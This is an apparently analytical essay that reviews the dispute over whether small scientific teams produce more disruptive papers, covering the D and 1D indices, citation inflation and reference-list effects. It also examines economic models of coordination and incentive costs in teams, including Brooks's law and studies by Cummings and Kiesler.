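This is good evidence that talent and field do not explain the whole gap, but it does not show that adding a member makes a paper less disruptive, because the same scientist may take on different projects alone and in a team. A physicist might work out a speculative idea alone, then join nine colleagues to measure a known quantity more precisely. Both papers could fall under the same broad topic, and the second might have been just as developmental if two people had written it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that their controls may miss detailed differences between an author's projects.

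The published paper nevertheless attributes most of the difference to team size. The data can't establish this, because nobody assigned the same project to teams of different sizes. Critics also argue that large teams' longer reference lists produce the gap in D, and comparing the same author's work across team sizes would not rule this out.

### Older references and later recognition

Larger teams also cite more recent and more popular work, while solo authors and small teams more often build on older and less popular papers. When Wu and colleagues ranked papers by the average age of their references, 7.2% of solo papers were in the 5% with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of papers by ten authors. According to the preprint, large teams are unlikely to be less aware of older work, since they have more people who might know it. If so, they know of it but choose not to build on it.

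James Evans, one of the three authors, compared the output of large teams to "blockbuster sequels" in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*. That fits the pattern in the references, which is not fully independent evidence about disruption. When a paper's references are obscure, few later papers cite them, so N_R is small and N_B is likely to be small too. A paper can therefore get a high D partly because it cites obscure work. Lingfei Wu recalls in *Small Teams Think Deep*, an account of how the study came about, that the idea behind the measure predicted this pattern before the team looked for it. He describes disruption as an eclipse, in which a paper outshines its references, and this is easier when the references are dim.

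Small teams do not search more widely in every respect. Wu and colleagues also measured how often papers combined references from journals that rarely appear together. These unusual combinations became slowly more common as teams grew to about ten authors, then fell sharply to below the level for solo authors. Additional members therefore help a team connect distant subjects up to a point, although each contributes less than the one before.

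Small teams wait longer for recognition. The study measured the delay with a "Sleeping Beauty" index, which is high when a paper receives few citations for years and then many at once. On average, papers by one or two authors ranked twice as high on this index as papers by ten. (The preprint instead gives the raw index, which was four times as high.) Disruptive papers were more likely than developmental ones to be among the most-cited 1% after 30 years, but less likely within the first 20. They were also more likely to be among the least-cited 10%, whether after a few years or several decades.

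Because of this delay, a study with a short citation window may miss part of what small teams contribute. Lin and colleagues argue in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that small teams' disruptive work takes a decade or more to gain recognition. Wu and colleagues used the longest window available for each paper.

Wu and colleagues also argue that large teams later build on the successes of small ones. They followed 2,640 highly cited papers by teams of up to three that had gained recognition late, and found that a growing share of the citations came from large teams. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because large teams were becoming more common everywhere. Teams of up to three wrote 91% of all papers in 1954 and 37% in 2014, so the share of citations from large teams would have risen for almost any older paper.

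### Funded teams and the reasons for the gap

Small teams with government grants did not show the usual advantage. In the preprint, Wu and colleagues found that small funded teams were no more disruptive than large ones, based on papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major agencies. The published version reports the same result for 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014, funded by five agencies in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. These papers had an average D of −0.0024, in the bottom 31% of papers from those years. Within the same journals and years, disruptive papers by small teams were about half as common among papers funded by the US National Science Foundation as among papers without recorded funding.

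The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write safe proposals because they expect this, or a team may feel bound to the plan it was funded to carry out. The study cannot distinguish between these reasons. It also cannot show that grants change what a team does, since agencies may choose developmental projects in the first place. The funded papers had only a few years to collect citations, so the data would miss some of the recognition that small teams receive later. But the unfunded papers had the same disadvantage, so this is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

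The researchers explain the gap between large and small teams in general mainly by risk. Large teams need a steady flow of money and success to support their members, so a failed project harms them more. Evans told Physics World (*Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist*, 2019) that small teams cannot compete with large ones at building on existing work, which pushes them towards less conventional ideas. He also thought that clashes within large teams reduce the number of ideas and steer members towards what they have in common.

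The explanation about clashes comes closest of these to a coordination cost, because a group can lose ideas while combining its members' views even if they all want the same thing. Attitudes to risk depend instead on incentives and on who bears the consequences of failure. Wu and colleagues measured neither clashes nor attitudes to risk. Their data contain author lists and citations, but not how teams divided the work, how long they met or what information they lost in passing it along.

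The funding result gives some reason to doubt that coordination is the main cause. A team of two has about as little coordinating to do with funding as without it. If easy coordination were enough to make small teams disruptive, funded small teams should have kept most of their advantage over large teams, unless funding agencies had screened out small teams' more disruptive projects.

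## Whether the small-team finding is an artefact of measurement

None of the thirteen checks on the 2019 result compared papers with equally long reference lists. Critics think differences in list length could explain most of the finding, because citing more earlier works can lower a paper's D even when nothing else about the paper changes.

In the earlier example, the paper has an N_F of 8, an N_B of 2, an N_R of 10 and a D of 0.30. If it had listed several more references, and 3 of the 8 papers in N_F also cited one of them, N_F would fall to 5 and N_B would rise to 5. If another 30 papers cited the added references but not the paper itself, N_R would rise to 40. D would then be (5 − 5) / (5 + 5 + 40), or 0.

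Moving later papers from N_F to N_B lowers D and can make it negative. Raising N_R only brings D closer to zero. Raising N_R alone would have lowered D from 0.30 to 0.12, but it would have raised D if D had been negative.

Whether the lower score is a mistake depends on why the reference list is longer. If the team added a few courtesy citations, the paper is as disruptive as it would have been without them. If the team cited more works because it built on more of them, the paper is more developmental and should have a lower D. An adjustment that removes every effect of list length could therefore remove part of a real difference between large and small teams.

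*What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), a review of research on D, describes several variants meant to reduce this problem. One of them, D5, counts a later paper in N_B only if it cites at least five of the references, so a single shared citation no longer makes a paper look developmental.

### Citation inflation

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, argued that D is unsuitable for comparing different periods. Researchers publish more papers each year, and each paper cites more works. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), they estimated that total citations grow by about 5% a year, doubling every 13.6 years. The average article in *Nature* cited 7 works in 1970 and 51 in 2020. This citation inflation raises N_R and pushes D towards zero. Teams grew over the same decades,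 so D could fall as team size rises even if neither affected the other.

Time can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues found the decline within separate periods too. But papers of the same age also differ in how many works they cite, and Petersen and colleagues suspect that these differences distort comparisons between individual papers. Watson and Crick's DNA paper, a favourite example of disruption, cites 6 works, while the Human Genome Project paper that defenders of D contrast with it has more than 200 authors and cites 452.

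To isolate the effect of longer reference lists, Petersen and colleagues simulated growing citation networks. D fell over time while the lists lengthened. When they froze the lists at 34 references, D began to rise. The simulation contains no teams, so it shows only that longer lists are enough to make D decline over time.

Petersen and colleagues tested this on real papers from the journal *PNAS*, which introduced a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus in 2011 and reviewed submissions in both formats the same way. They compared 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015. Articles in PNAS Plus had 57 references on average, compared with 41 in the standard format, but similar numbers of authors and citations. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and the longer reference lists accounted for all of the difference.

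This comparison used the absolute value of D, which ignores whether a score is positive or negative. It is good evidence that long lists pull scores towards zero, but it can't show whether they make disruptive papers look developmental. The objection to the team-size result depends on that second effect.

The researchers tested team size directly with a regression on 7.8 million articles from 1,000 journals, published between 1995 and 2015. They used a five-year citation window and measured each article's D relative to others in the same journal and year. Before they adjusted for anything else, D fell with team size, as in the 2019 study. Ten-author articles scored 0.12 standard deviations below solo articles, and 25-author articles scored 0.26 below.

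After Petersen and colleagues adjusted for the number of references and citations, two-author articles still scored 0.04 standard deviations below solo articles, but ten-author articles now scored 0.01 above them and 25-author articles 0.05 above. The researchers consider the difference of 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and teams of 25 too small to matter for science policy.

The evidence that the effect is small is stronger than the evidence for its direction. Adjusting for citations is open to question because D is calculated from the papers that cite an article. Holding the number of those papers fixed could hide a real effect of team size or create a false one.

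### Short and long citation windows

In their 2025 reply, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin and colleagues attributed the positive effect of team size to the five-year window, which they argued would miss much of the late recognition of small teams' work. They re-ran the regression from the 2023 paper with the same model, software and selection rules. The effect was positive at five years, as Petersen and colleagues had found, but turned negative at about ten years and remained negative at 20 and 25.

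The papers with longer windows were also older, so a change in science between 1995 and 2015 could have produced the same pattern. Lin and colleagues therefore compared short and long windows for the same 676,831 papers from 2005, and the sign changed again. They describe the longer window as twenty years. Their citation data for the other tests end in 2020, which would allow only fifteen, but either length is past the ten-year turning point.

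The regressions in the reply also adjust for the length of reference lists. Large teams still scored lower after that adjustment, whatever the window, which suggests that long lists are not the whole explanation. However, the adjustment may be incomplete, because it assumes that D changes with list length along a simple curve. If that curve fits poorly, some of the distortion would remain. Lin and colleagues also didn't re-run the version that compares articles within the same journal and year, because they expected similar results.

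So the positive effect in the 2024 regression depends at least partly on its short window. The reply did not settle whether adjusting for references differently would also reverse the long-run result.

### Equalizing the reference lists

In October 2026, Huang and Xie tried a different adjustment on 47.1 million OpenAlex publications, each with at least five references and one citation. Without adjustment, D fell as team size grew in every window they tried, from 2 to 30 years, and also with no time limit.

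*Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes a parallel dispute in *Nature* about whether D has declined over time. Critics there attribute the measured decline to database records that list no references, which automatically have a D of 1. Such records cannot explain the gap in D between small and large teams, because the gap persists when the analysis includes only papers with at least five references.

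Solo papers have short reference lists more often than team papers do. To make the lists comparable, Huang and Xie randomly removed references from papers of each larger team size until the distribution of list lengths matched that of solo papers, then recalculated D. They did this mainly for papers published before 1990, which could be followed for 30 years. After this adjustment, D rose with team size in every time window.

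The deletion that produced this reversal may overcorrect. Suppose a later paper cites a team's paper and one of its 30 references. If the researchers delete 20 of the 30 at random, there is a two-thirds chance that they delete the shared reference. The later paper then moves from N_B to N_F, even though it cites the earlier work. Ten randomly chosen references are also unlike the ten an author would choose for a short list, which would probably be more central to the paper. Because solo papers kept all their references, any such error would favour teams.

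Huang and Xie describe the deletion as a diagnostic and base no causal claim on it. It shows that the direction of the result is sensitive to list length, but not what large teams' papers would have scored if their authors had written shorter lists.

Their explanation also requires larger teams to cite more works, which the supplementary data only partly support. In every decade, the average solo paper had more references than the average three-author paper (24.7 compared with 20.4 in the 1980s, for example). Teams of ten or more cited more works than solo authors in the 2010s (43.1 compared with 35.8), but slightly fewer from the 1970s to the 1990s. Averages can mislead here, because a few solo papers with very long reference lists could outweigh many with short ones. The explanation therefore depends on there being many solo papers with short lists, not on references rising steadily with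 each additional author.

Short reference lists matter because D changes most steeply among them. In Huang and Xie's data, average D fell quickly as the number of references grew, turned negative at about 11, reached its lowest point at about 30, and then stayed close to zero. A difference between 35 and 43 references would therefore have little effect on D.

To see how much of this decline was mechanical, they shuffled the links in the citation network while keeping each paper's number of references and citations almost exactly the same. This should remove any information about disruption. D still fell by 0.0141 as reference lists lengthened, about 85% of the 0.0165 fall in the real network. But it never turned negative, because later papers rarely cited both a paper and its references once the links were random. The shuffled network therefore reproduces the fall towards zero but doesn't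 explain the negative scores of developmental papers.

### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D. It calculates a separate disruption score for each reference *r* and takes the average:

D_r = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

1D = the sum of D_r over all references, divided by the number of references

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not *r*, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only *r*. Each additional reference adds a score to the average but does not increase the counts for the other references. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) uses the same average, which it credits to an earlier study by Deng and colleagues (2025).

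D and 1D can differ in sign. Suppose 10 later papers cite a paper that has two references. Eight of them also cite the first reference, which another 10 papers cite without citing the paper itself, so the score for that reference is (2 − 8) / (2 + 8 + 10), or −0.30. Only one later paper cites the second reference, and it is one of the eight, so the score for that reference is (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.80. The average of the two scores, 1D, is 0.25, but D treats the references as a group, so it is −0.30.

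Huang and Xie tested which measure better separated 1,469 celebrated papers from the rest. The celebrated papers came from six lists, including Nobel Prize and Turing Award papers. They measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen celebrated paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A measure no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

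The AUC of 1D was between 0.94 and 0.98 on all six lists. D did much worse, with AUCs of 0.79 for the Turing Award, 0.73 for the Nobel Prize and 0.26 for the journal *Science*'s breakthroughs of the year, which usually scored below ordinary papers. The length of the reference list had an AUC between 0.31 and 0.65, so 1D was not simply measuring length.

On the new measure, larger teams were more disruptive. The average score rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Scores rose with team size in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The size of the rise is less clear, because a figure caption in the supplement gives it as 0.019 instead of 0.06. The comparison also leaves out papers that nobody cited, which made up 39% of solo papers and 14.5% of papers by ten or more authors.

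Huang and Xie cite Nobel-winning papers as further evidence for large teams. These papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same broad area and decade. But the test included about 470 Nobel papers, so two papers with a thousand authors each would be enough to produce the whole difference in averages.

### The Nobel papers that changed sign

Lin and colleagues answered later the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their main example is a 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues on Bose–Einstein condensation, in which atoms cooled almost to absolute zero behave as a single quantum object. Anderson and colleagues had first achieved this earlier that year, in rubidium. Davis's team did it in sodium and produced a condensate more than a hundred times larger. The 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics recognized this work, but Lin and colleagues regard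 it as an extension of Anderson's discovery.

The paper's D is −0.55, and its 1D is +0.61. The scores for four of its references show why:

| Reference | Approximate citations | Score for this reference |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, condensation in rubidium | 5,000 | −0.59 |
| Bradley and colleagues, parallel work in lithium | 2,000 | −0.04 |
| Petrich and colleagues, a magnetic trap | 350 | +0.89 |
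| Adams and colleagues, an optical trap | 150 | +0.96 |

1D gives every reference the same weight, so the two papers on traps count as much as the two much better-known papers on condensation. An equal average of these four scores is about +0.31, while weighting them by citations would give about −0.34. Huang and Xie also define a citation-weighted form of 1D, but their reported results use equal weights.

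Other Nobel papers also changed sign. Lin and colleagues examined the 107 with a negative D, and 106 of them had a positive 1D. So 1D classifies almost no major work as developmental.

The score for a reference can be negative only if more than half of the papers that cite the work also cite that reference. This is impossible if the reference has fewer than half as many citations as the work. Suppose a work has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if all 100 papers that cite the reference also cite the work, the other 900 cite the work but not the reference. The score for this reference is then (900 − 100) / 1,000, or 0.80.

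A famous paper usually has many more citations than most of its references, so it will have a high 1D almost regardless of how it relates to its main predecessor. This helps to explain why 1D is so good at finding prize-winning papers. It also weakens the result about teams, because papers by larger teams receive more citations on average, and that alone would tend to raise their 1D. Huang and Xie don't report comparing teams whose papers had similar numbers of citations.

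Lin and colleagues discarded the sign of D and used only its distance from zero. This raised the AUC for Nobel papers from 0.78 to 0.89, compared with 0.97 for 1D. Part of 1D's advantage may therefore come from separating important papers from unimportant ones, which is a different task from separating disruption from development.

The Davis example is weaker evidence than the arithmetic. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that D often fails when two papers make the same discovery at about the same time. If one paper cites the other, later papers that cite both count as evidence that the first built on the second. In an extreme case, the single citation between them can change the first paper's D from 1 to −1. Anderson's and Davis's papers appeared in the same year, so the Davis paper's low D may partly reflect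 a simultaneous discovery.

The example is not an independent test of D either, because D's defenders had already classified the paper as developmental. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) reports that the 2019 researchers showed the example paper to the scientists in their survey as an illustration of developmental work.

### An outside comparison

In November 2026 a third group, Zhou, Zhang and Bi, tested both measures in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*. They calculated D, 1D and six other variants for 10.7 million papers from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database whose records are now part of OpenAlex. They used five lists of honoured papers and, for comparison, reported the AUC of a plain citation count, which neither side had done.

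| Honoured papers | Number | AUC of D | AUC of 1D | AUC of citation count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 35 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Lasker Awards (medicine) | 196 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Nobel Prize | 63 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 51 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| *Science* breakthroughs of the year | 247 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Citation counts beat every disruption measure on every list. Zhou and colleagues found that adding 1D to the citation count improved the AUC on only one list, by less than 0.005. Adding D improved it noticeably only for the Turing Award, by 0.025. The small gain from 1D fits its formula, which gives a higher score to a paper with more citations than its references. These results also make the prize test, Huang and Xie's main argument for 1D, poor evidence that 1D measures disruption.

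Prizes are no better as evidence that D is a valid measure. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the citation network, Nobel papers kept their high D scores, so the numbers of references and citations largely explained those scores. Once they accounted for citations, D did not help predict which papers had won.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the measures gave plausible results for ordinary papers. D fell as reference lists lengthened, as Huang and Xie had said, but 1D rose, and its correlation with list length was stronger. Review articles also scored as more disruptive than original research on 1D, on average, which is hard to defend because reviews mainly summarize earlier work. Original research scored higher on D, as expected.

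D had a different weakness in that it takes a long time to settle. More than 60% of papers had a higher D ten years after publication than after five. This supports the objection to the five-year window, though Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the rise was larger for small teams. They conclude that none of the eight measures is satisfactory. They also warn that a measure of disruption need not identify Nobel Prize work, and that for such famous papers any measure can add little to a citation count.

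Larrègue and Gingras (2026) make a more basic criticism that would apply to both D and 1D. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, they argue that citation patterns can't reveal innovation because scientists cite for too many different reasons. They re-examined the data from a 2026 study of scientists' ages and found that the countries with the largest shares of papers with a positive D were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%). India's share was 34.3% and China's was 26.9%.

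Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small research systems may cite local work instead of the international literature, which would raise their papers' disruption score, D, without any breakthrough. If solo authors and large teams also differ in whose work they engage with, citation habits could produce a gap in D between them. Comparing papers by the same scientist, as Wu and colleagues did, removes some of these differences, but not differences between that scientist's own projects.

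### Two contradictions in the same database

Both sides of the October 2026 exchange used OpenAlex, but they disagree about how D changes with the length of a paper's reference list. Huang and Xie found that D fell steeply as lists grew longer. Lin and colleagues examined 9.4 million journal articles published between 1900 and 2015 and found no consistent trend in D among papers with the same number of authors, though 1D rose with list length.

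The choice of papers may explain the disagreement. Huang and Xie included publications other than journal articles, and the fall in their data came mostly between 5 and 30 references. They note that very short reference lists are especially common among editorials and comments. If editorials and comments caused much of the fall, it could be weaker in a sample of journal articles. Neither side has run its analysis on the other's sample. Zhou and colleagues' correlation supports Huang and Xie on this point, and the *PNAS* comparison also shows that list length affects D, at least in magnitude.

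The second contradiction is about team size. After equalizing the lengths of the reference lists, Huang and Xie found that large teams had higher D scores. Lin and colleagues compared papers that already had the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). In each group, papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the most developmental 5%, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more.

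This second method is better because it keeps the citations that authors really made. It gives good evidence that reference lists do not fully explain why large teams produce so much strongly developmental work. But Lin and colleagues reported only the bottom 5% of scores, and showing that small teams are more disruptive would also require the top 5%. A paper with many citations tends to have a D farther from zero in either direction, because N_R is smaller relative to its own citations. Large teams' papers have more citations, so they might be more common at both ends of the scale.

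The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than either side's title. Three research groups have found that unadjusted D falls as teams grow. Some of the fall probably comes from reference lists, and part of the rest seems to come from a real tendency for large teams to develop existing work. It is unclear whether large teams also do less disruptive work. The claim that they do more depends on deleting references or on a measure that favours highly cited papers, and neither approach is convincing.

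For the argument about AI, this makes the disruption half of the second premise a weak foundation.

### Tests that could settle it

Choosing between D and 1D requires papers that experts have labelled as disruptive or developmental, with the two groups similarly well known. The 2019 survey is a start, and D separated its disruptive papers from its developmental ones with an AUC of 0.83. Running 1D on the same papers, in both its equal and citation-weighted forms, would test Lin and colleagues' claim that it can't tell the two kinds apart. A larger panel should then label new papers without first seeing examples chosen to match D.

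The most useful comparison of team sizes would use papers from the same field and year with the same number of references, follow them for at least ten years, and report the whole range of scores. It should be repeated for papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes, and for papers with similar numbers of citations, because citations affect both measures. Open data would let both sides check the result. Curry and Waltman note that the *Nature* dispute dragged on partly because the original researchers were not allowed to share their Web of Science records.

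If small teams still had more papers in the top 5% of D, the 2019 finding would withstand the most serious objection to it. If large teams' papers were instead more likely to fall in the top 5% as well as the bottom 5%, there would be no shortfall in disruption for coordination costs to explain.

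## What coordination costs are and how much they explain

Larger teams seem to produce less per person, however the dispute over disruption is resolved. The third premise of the argument is that coordination causes much of this loss. Whether that is true depends on how much of the loss would remain if everyone had the same goal.

### One goal, different information

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams, which Radner (2018) defines in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as groups of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Such a team has no incentive problem, as Groves (1973) points out in *Incentives in Teams*, but it still has to work out who should observe what, who should tell whom, and how each member should act on what they know.

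Suppose two researchers share a laboratory that has the budget for one more experiment. Each has done a pilot study of her own idea and knows whether it is good or bad. A good idea is worth 10 and a bad one is worth nothing, and each idea has an even chance of being good. If they pick one without talking, the experiment is worth 5 on average. If they compare results first, they can run a good experiment whenever at least one idea is good, which happens three times in four, so the average rises to 7.5.

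If the pair hold a meeting that takes up time worth 1, they are left with 6.5. One person who had done both pilot studies would have had 7.5 without a meeting. The pair's coordination cost is therefore 1 if they meet and 2.5 if they don't, even though they agree completely about what they want.

As a team grows, telling everyone everything soon takes more effort than it is worth. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, studied a team with many production processes, each with its own manager, and one person who divides resources among the processes. They compared ways of sharing information, since a manager who makes only local decisions may not need to know much about the other processes.

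Now suppose each of the two researchers wants her own idea chosen because she would then be first author on the paper. If both call their ideas good whatever the pilot studies found, the meeting is useless and the average falls back to 5. The lost 2.5 is now an incentive cost, and a longer meeting would not recover it. Groves analysed this kind of problem in an organization whose managers can gain by sending false information to its head. He found pay rules that make it in the managers' interest to report accurately, and the head needs no extra information to apply them.

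*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) deals with a conflict over effort. Border's (2004) lecture notes on that article, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, describe the problem as how to pay members who can see the team's total output but not one another's effort. Suppose an extra hour of work adds 100 to the output, and the person who does it would need 40 to make up for the tiredness and lost leisure. In a team of two that shares its output equally, she receives 50 and does the work. In a team of five she would receive only 20, so she doesn't do it, although the team would have gained 60 overall. Holmstrom's remedy requires someone outside the team who can keep some of what it earns, such as an owner who pays a bonus only when output reaches a target.

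Incentive costs can also grow with team size. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, showed that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only the team's joint output. A drop in output per person as teams grow therefore does not, by itself, show whether communication or motivation caused it.

Economists also tend to use "coordination costs" for both. *A Review of Economic Perspectives on Collaboration in Science* (Furman and Gaule, 2013) notes that the term covers difficulties of communication, differences in goals, and incentive problems such as free riding. A finding of large coordination costs in this broad sense therefore doesn't show that people with a single goal would lose as much.

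The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy used the term "coordination costs" broadly in an influential 1992 model of specialization. In the model, workers get better at a task the more time they spend learning it, so a team gains if each member does a narrower job. But narrower jobs require more members, and each new member makes the team harder to coordinate. The team should stop dividing its work when the gain from another specialist is less than the added coordination cost. As knowledge accumulates, specialists become more valuable, so a larger team is worthwhile despite its higher coordination costs.

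A team can therefore have substantial coordination costs and still be the best way to organize the work. If specialization raises hourly output by 30% and coordination takes 10% of everyone's time, the team produces 17% more than its members would working alone. Removing the coordination cost would raise the team's output by another 11%, but breaking up the team would also lose the benefit of specialization.

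### Brooks's law and a model of team size

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, gave the best-known account of why coordination gets harder as teams grow. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New members need training from people who are already busy, and each new member adds lines of communication within the team.

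A team of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, because each person can pair with n − 1 others and each pair counts once. Doubling a team from four people to eight therefore raises the number of possible links from 6 to 28. In *Science Policy Research Report*, a review of studies of scientific teams, Cummings (2018) uses this count to explain why coordination gets harder as teams grow.

A simple model turns this count into a cost. Suppose each link takes up a share *c* of each member's time. A member has n − 1 links, so the time left for research is 1 − c(n − 1), and the team's output is

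n(1 − c(n − 1))

measured in the work of people with no links to maintain. The table uses c = 0.02, or about 48 minutes of a 40-hour week for each colleague.

| Team size | Links | Time each member spends on links | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 8% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 18% | 8.2 |
| 15 | 105 | 28% | 10.8 |
| 25 | 300 | 48% | 13.0 |
| 40 | 780 | 78% | 8.8 |
| 51 | 1,275 | 100% | 0.0 |

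A new member adds one person's time but takes some from everyone else. If coordination between each pair of members takes a fraction *c* of both people's time, adding one person to a team of *n* raises output by 1 − 2*cn*. When *c* is 0.02, the eleventh member adds 0.6 of a person's work and the twenty-sixth adds nothing. Output peaks near 25 people, who together do about 13 people's worth of work. If coordination between each pair took half as much time, output would peak at about 50 people and be about twice as high.

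Cummings considers a funding agency that has $1.5 million left and must choose between one team of 15 and three teams of five. In the model, the large team produces 10.8 and the three small teams produce a combined 13.8. Cummings also expects the small teams to publish more if the work is closely interdependent. If members can work mostly on their own, he expects the large team to publish more because it can divide the labour better. The model leaves out the benefits of dividing labour and of learning from colleagues' expertise.

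It also assumes that everyone talks to everyone. The joint Higgs boson paper had more than 5,000 authors. If each had to keep in touch with all the others, spending just 28 seconds a week on each colleague would leave no time for physics. Very large collaborations can exist only because most members never need to speak to one another.

### Hierarchy and modular division

Suppose the team of 25 splits into five groups of five, each with a leader. Members talk to everyone in their own group, and the five leaders also talk to one another. The number of links falls from 300 to 60. Ordinary members spend 8% of their time on links and leaders 16%, so the team's output rises from 13.0 to 22.6.

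Adding another level of leaders works just as well. With 125 people in 25 groups of five, the 25 leaders can form five groups of their own, each with a senior leader. The organization then has 310 links instead of 7,750, and its output is 112.6. The loss is still about 10%, as it was with 25 people, because each added person contributes about nine-tenths of their output however many people are already there. On these assumptions, coordination does not limit the size of the organization, and removing every link would raise its output by only 11%.

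But hierarchy can reduce quality even as it saves time. Suppose, for illustration, that a useful fact has a 90% chance of surviving each time one person passes it to another. In the organization of 25, a fact has to pass through two leaders to reach an ordinary member of another group, so it has a 73% chance of getting there. With 125 people it may have to pass through four leaders, which lowers the chance to 59%. A leader may also fail to recognize that a detail matters to somebody three groups away. A team that spends little time on coordination can therefore still lose a lot of useful information.

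A team can avoid some of this loss by dividing the work into parts that barely affect one another. Groves describes an extreme case, a conglomerate in which each unit's results depend only on decisions by its own manager and the head. The managers exchange messages only with the head, so 25 managers need just 25 links, but the head has to maintain all of them.

This modular division works when people know in advance where one part ends and the next begins. The Human Genome Project could assign different stretches of DNA to different laboratories. A group trying to find out why an experiment keeps failing can't divide its work as easily, because the cause may lie in the chemistry, the instrument or the analysis, and each result changes what the other members should check. Research therefore requires more communication when discoveries change the plan more often.

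### How much of the slowdown lost time could explain

The model gives a rough upper limit on the share of the fall in research productivity that lost time could explain. If each link took 2% of a member's time, the growth of the average science and engineering team from 1.9 authors in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000 would have reduced output per person by about 3%. Even if each link took 10%, the reduction would have been about 18%.

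These figures are crude because author lists miss many of the people who work on a project. The model also puts a more general limit on how much coordination costs can explain. At its most productive size, a team in the model spends just under half its time on links, whatever the value of *c*. A manager who wanted more output would then start another team instead of adding people. So if semiconductor researchers had spent no time on coordination in 1971 and had since reached the worst loss a sensible manager would accept, their output per person would have halved. The measured fall was 18-fold, which would leave a ninefold fall to explain.

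The time people spend in meetings and on messages is unlikely to be the main reason developing chips now takes so many more researchers. Managers may still let teams grow too large, however, and the limit does not cover separate laboratories doing the same work or bad decisions caused by missing information.

### Coordination and output in research teams

Reviewing field studies of scientists, Cummings found that larger teams generally report poorer coordination but also produce more papers, patents and citations. None of the studies found that total output stayed level or fell as teams grew. Output per person could still fall, since a tenth member can add to the total but contribute less than the average of the first nine.

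The evidence on output and the evidence on coordination come mostly from different studies. The large studies, covering up to 32.5 million papers, measured output but not how the teams worked. The three studies of scientists that examined how teams worked covered 491, 159 and 62 projects. The study of 159 projects found more misunderstandings and cultural differences in larger teams.

Cummings found no experiment that assigned scientists to teams of different sizes. He also warns that publication databases include only the teams that succeeded. A team has to form, usually win a grant, finish the work and publish before its members appear as authors. Large teams that fell apart because they couldn't coordinate are missing, so estimates of coordination costs from these databases are probably too low. The number of authors can also understate a team's size, because people join and leave during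 a project. In one of his examples, nine people work on a project that ends with five authors.

*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) provides the most direct evidence for the third premise. Cummings and Kiesler studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation and recorded how the researchers coordinated and what they achieved, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects with more universities had fewer coordination activities and fewer achievements. The most useful activities were dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators.

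A statistical analysis indicated that insufficient coordination explained why projects with more universities achieved less. The study does not use D, so the dispute over disruption does not affect it. But projects that are going badly may stop holding meetings, so the lack of coordination could be partly a result of failure. Researchers at different universities may also have different priorities, and some may skip meetings because they care more about their own projects than the joint one.

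The loss in these projects came from too little coordination, whereas people in the link model lose time because they coordinate with everyone. Cutting meetings would have made the projects worse. In an earlier study of 62 projects, Cummings and Kiesler likewise treated fewer meetings and less knowledge transfer as signs of a coordination problem.

Cummings describes a 2013 study he wrote with three colleagues, which followed research groups over time and found that an additional member contributed less in groups that covered more disciplines or institutions. Differences in expertise seem to make additional members harder to use, perhaps because people from different fields need longer to explain things to one another or disagree about what the project is for.

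### Credit and the MIT scientists

Michael Bikard, Fiona Murray and Joshua Gans followed 661 faculty members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over three decades and compared each scientist's collaborations with the citations to their papers. *Scientific Teamwork* (Gans and Murray, 2016) summarizes the results. If credit for a paper is divided equally among its authors, papers with more than three authors were, on average, a poor use of a scientist's time. The researchers infer that large teams wasted a lot of time or took it away from other projects.

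The scientists kept joining such teams. Their choices would make sense if each of a paper's n authors received 1/√n of the credit instead. On a paper with four authors, each would get half the credit of a solo paper, and the four shares would add up to the credit for two solo papers. A collaboration could therefore help a scientist's career even if it reduced the total amount of good work.

This result, which is based on citations rather than D, supports the claim that output per scientist falls in larger teams. But it does not show that coordination causes the whole loss. The estimate of lost time comes from publication records, not from observing how people spent their time, so it could include waiting, training students or carrying a colleague who did little. Generous credit is a separate incentive problem that makes teams too large even if their members communicate perfectly.

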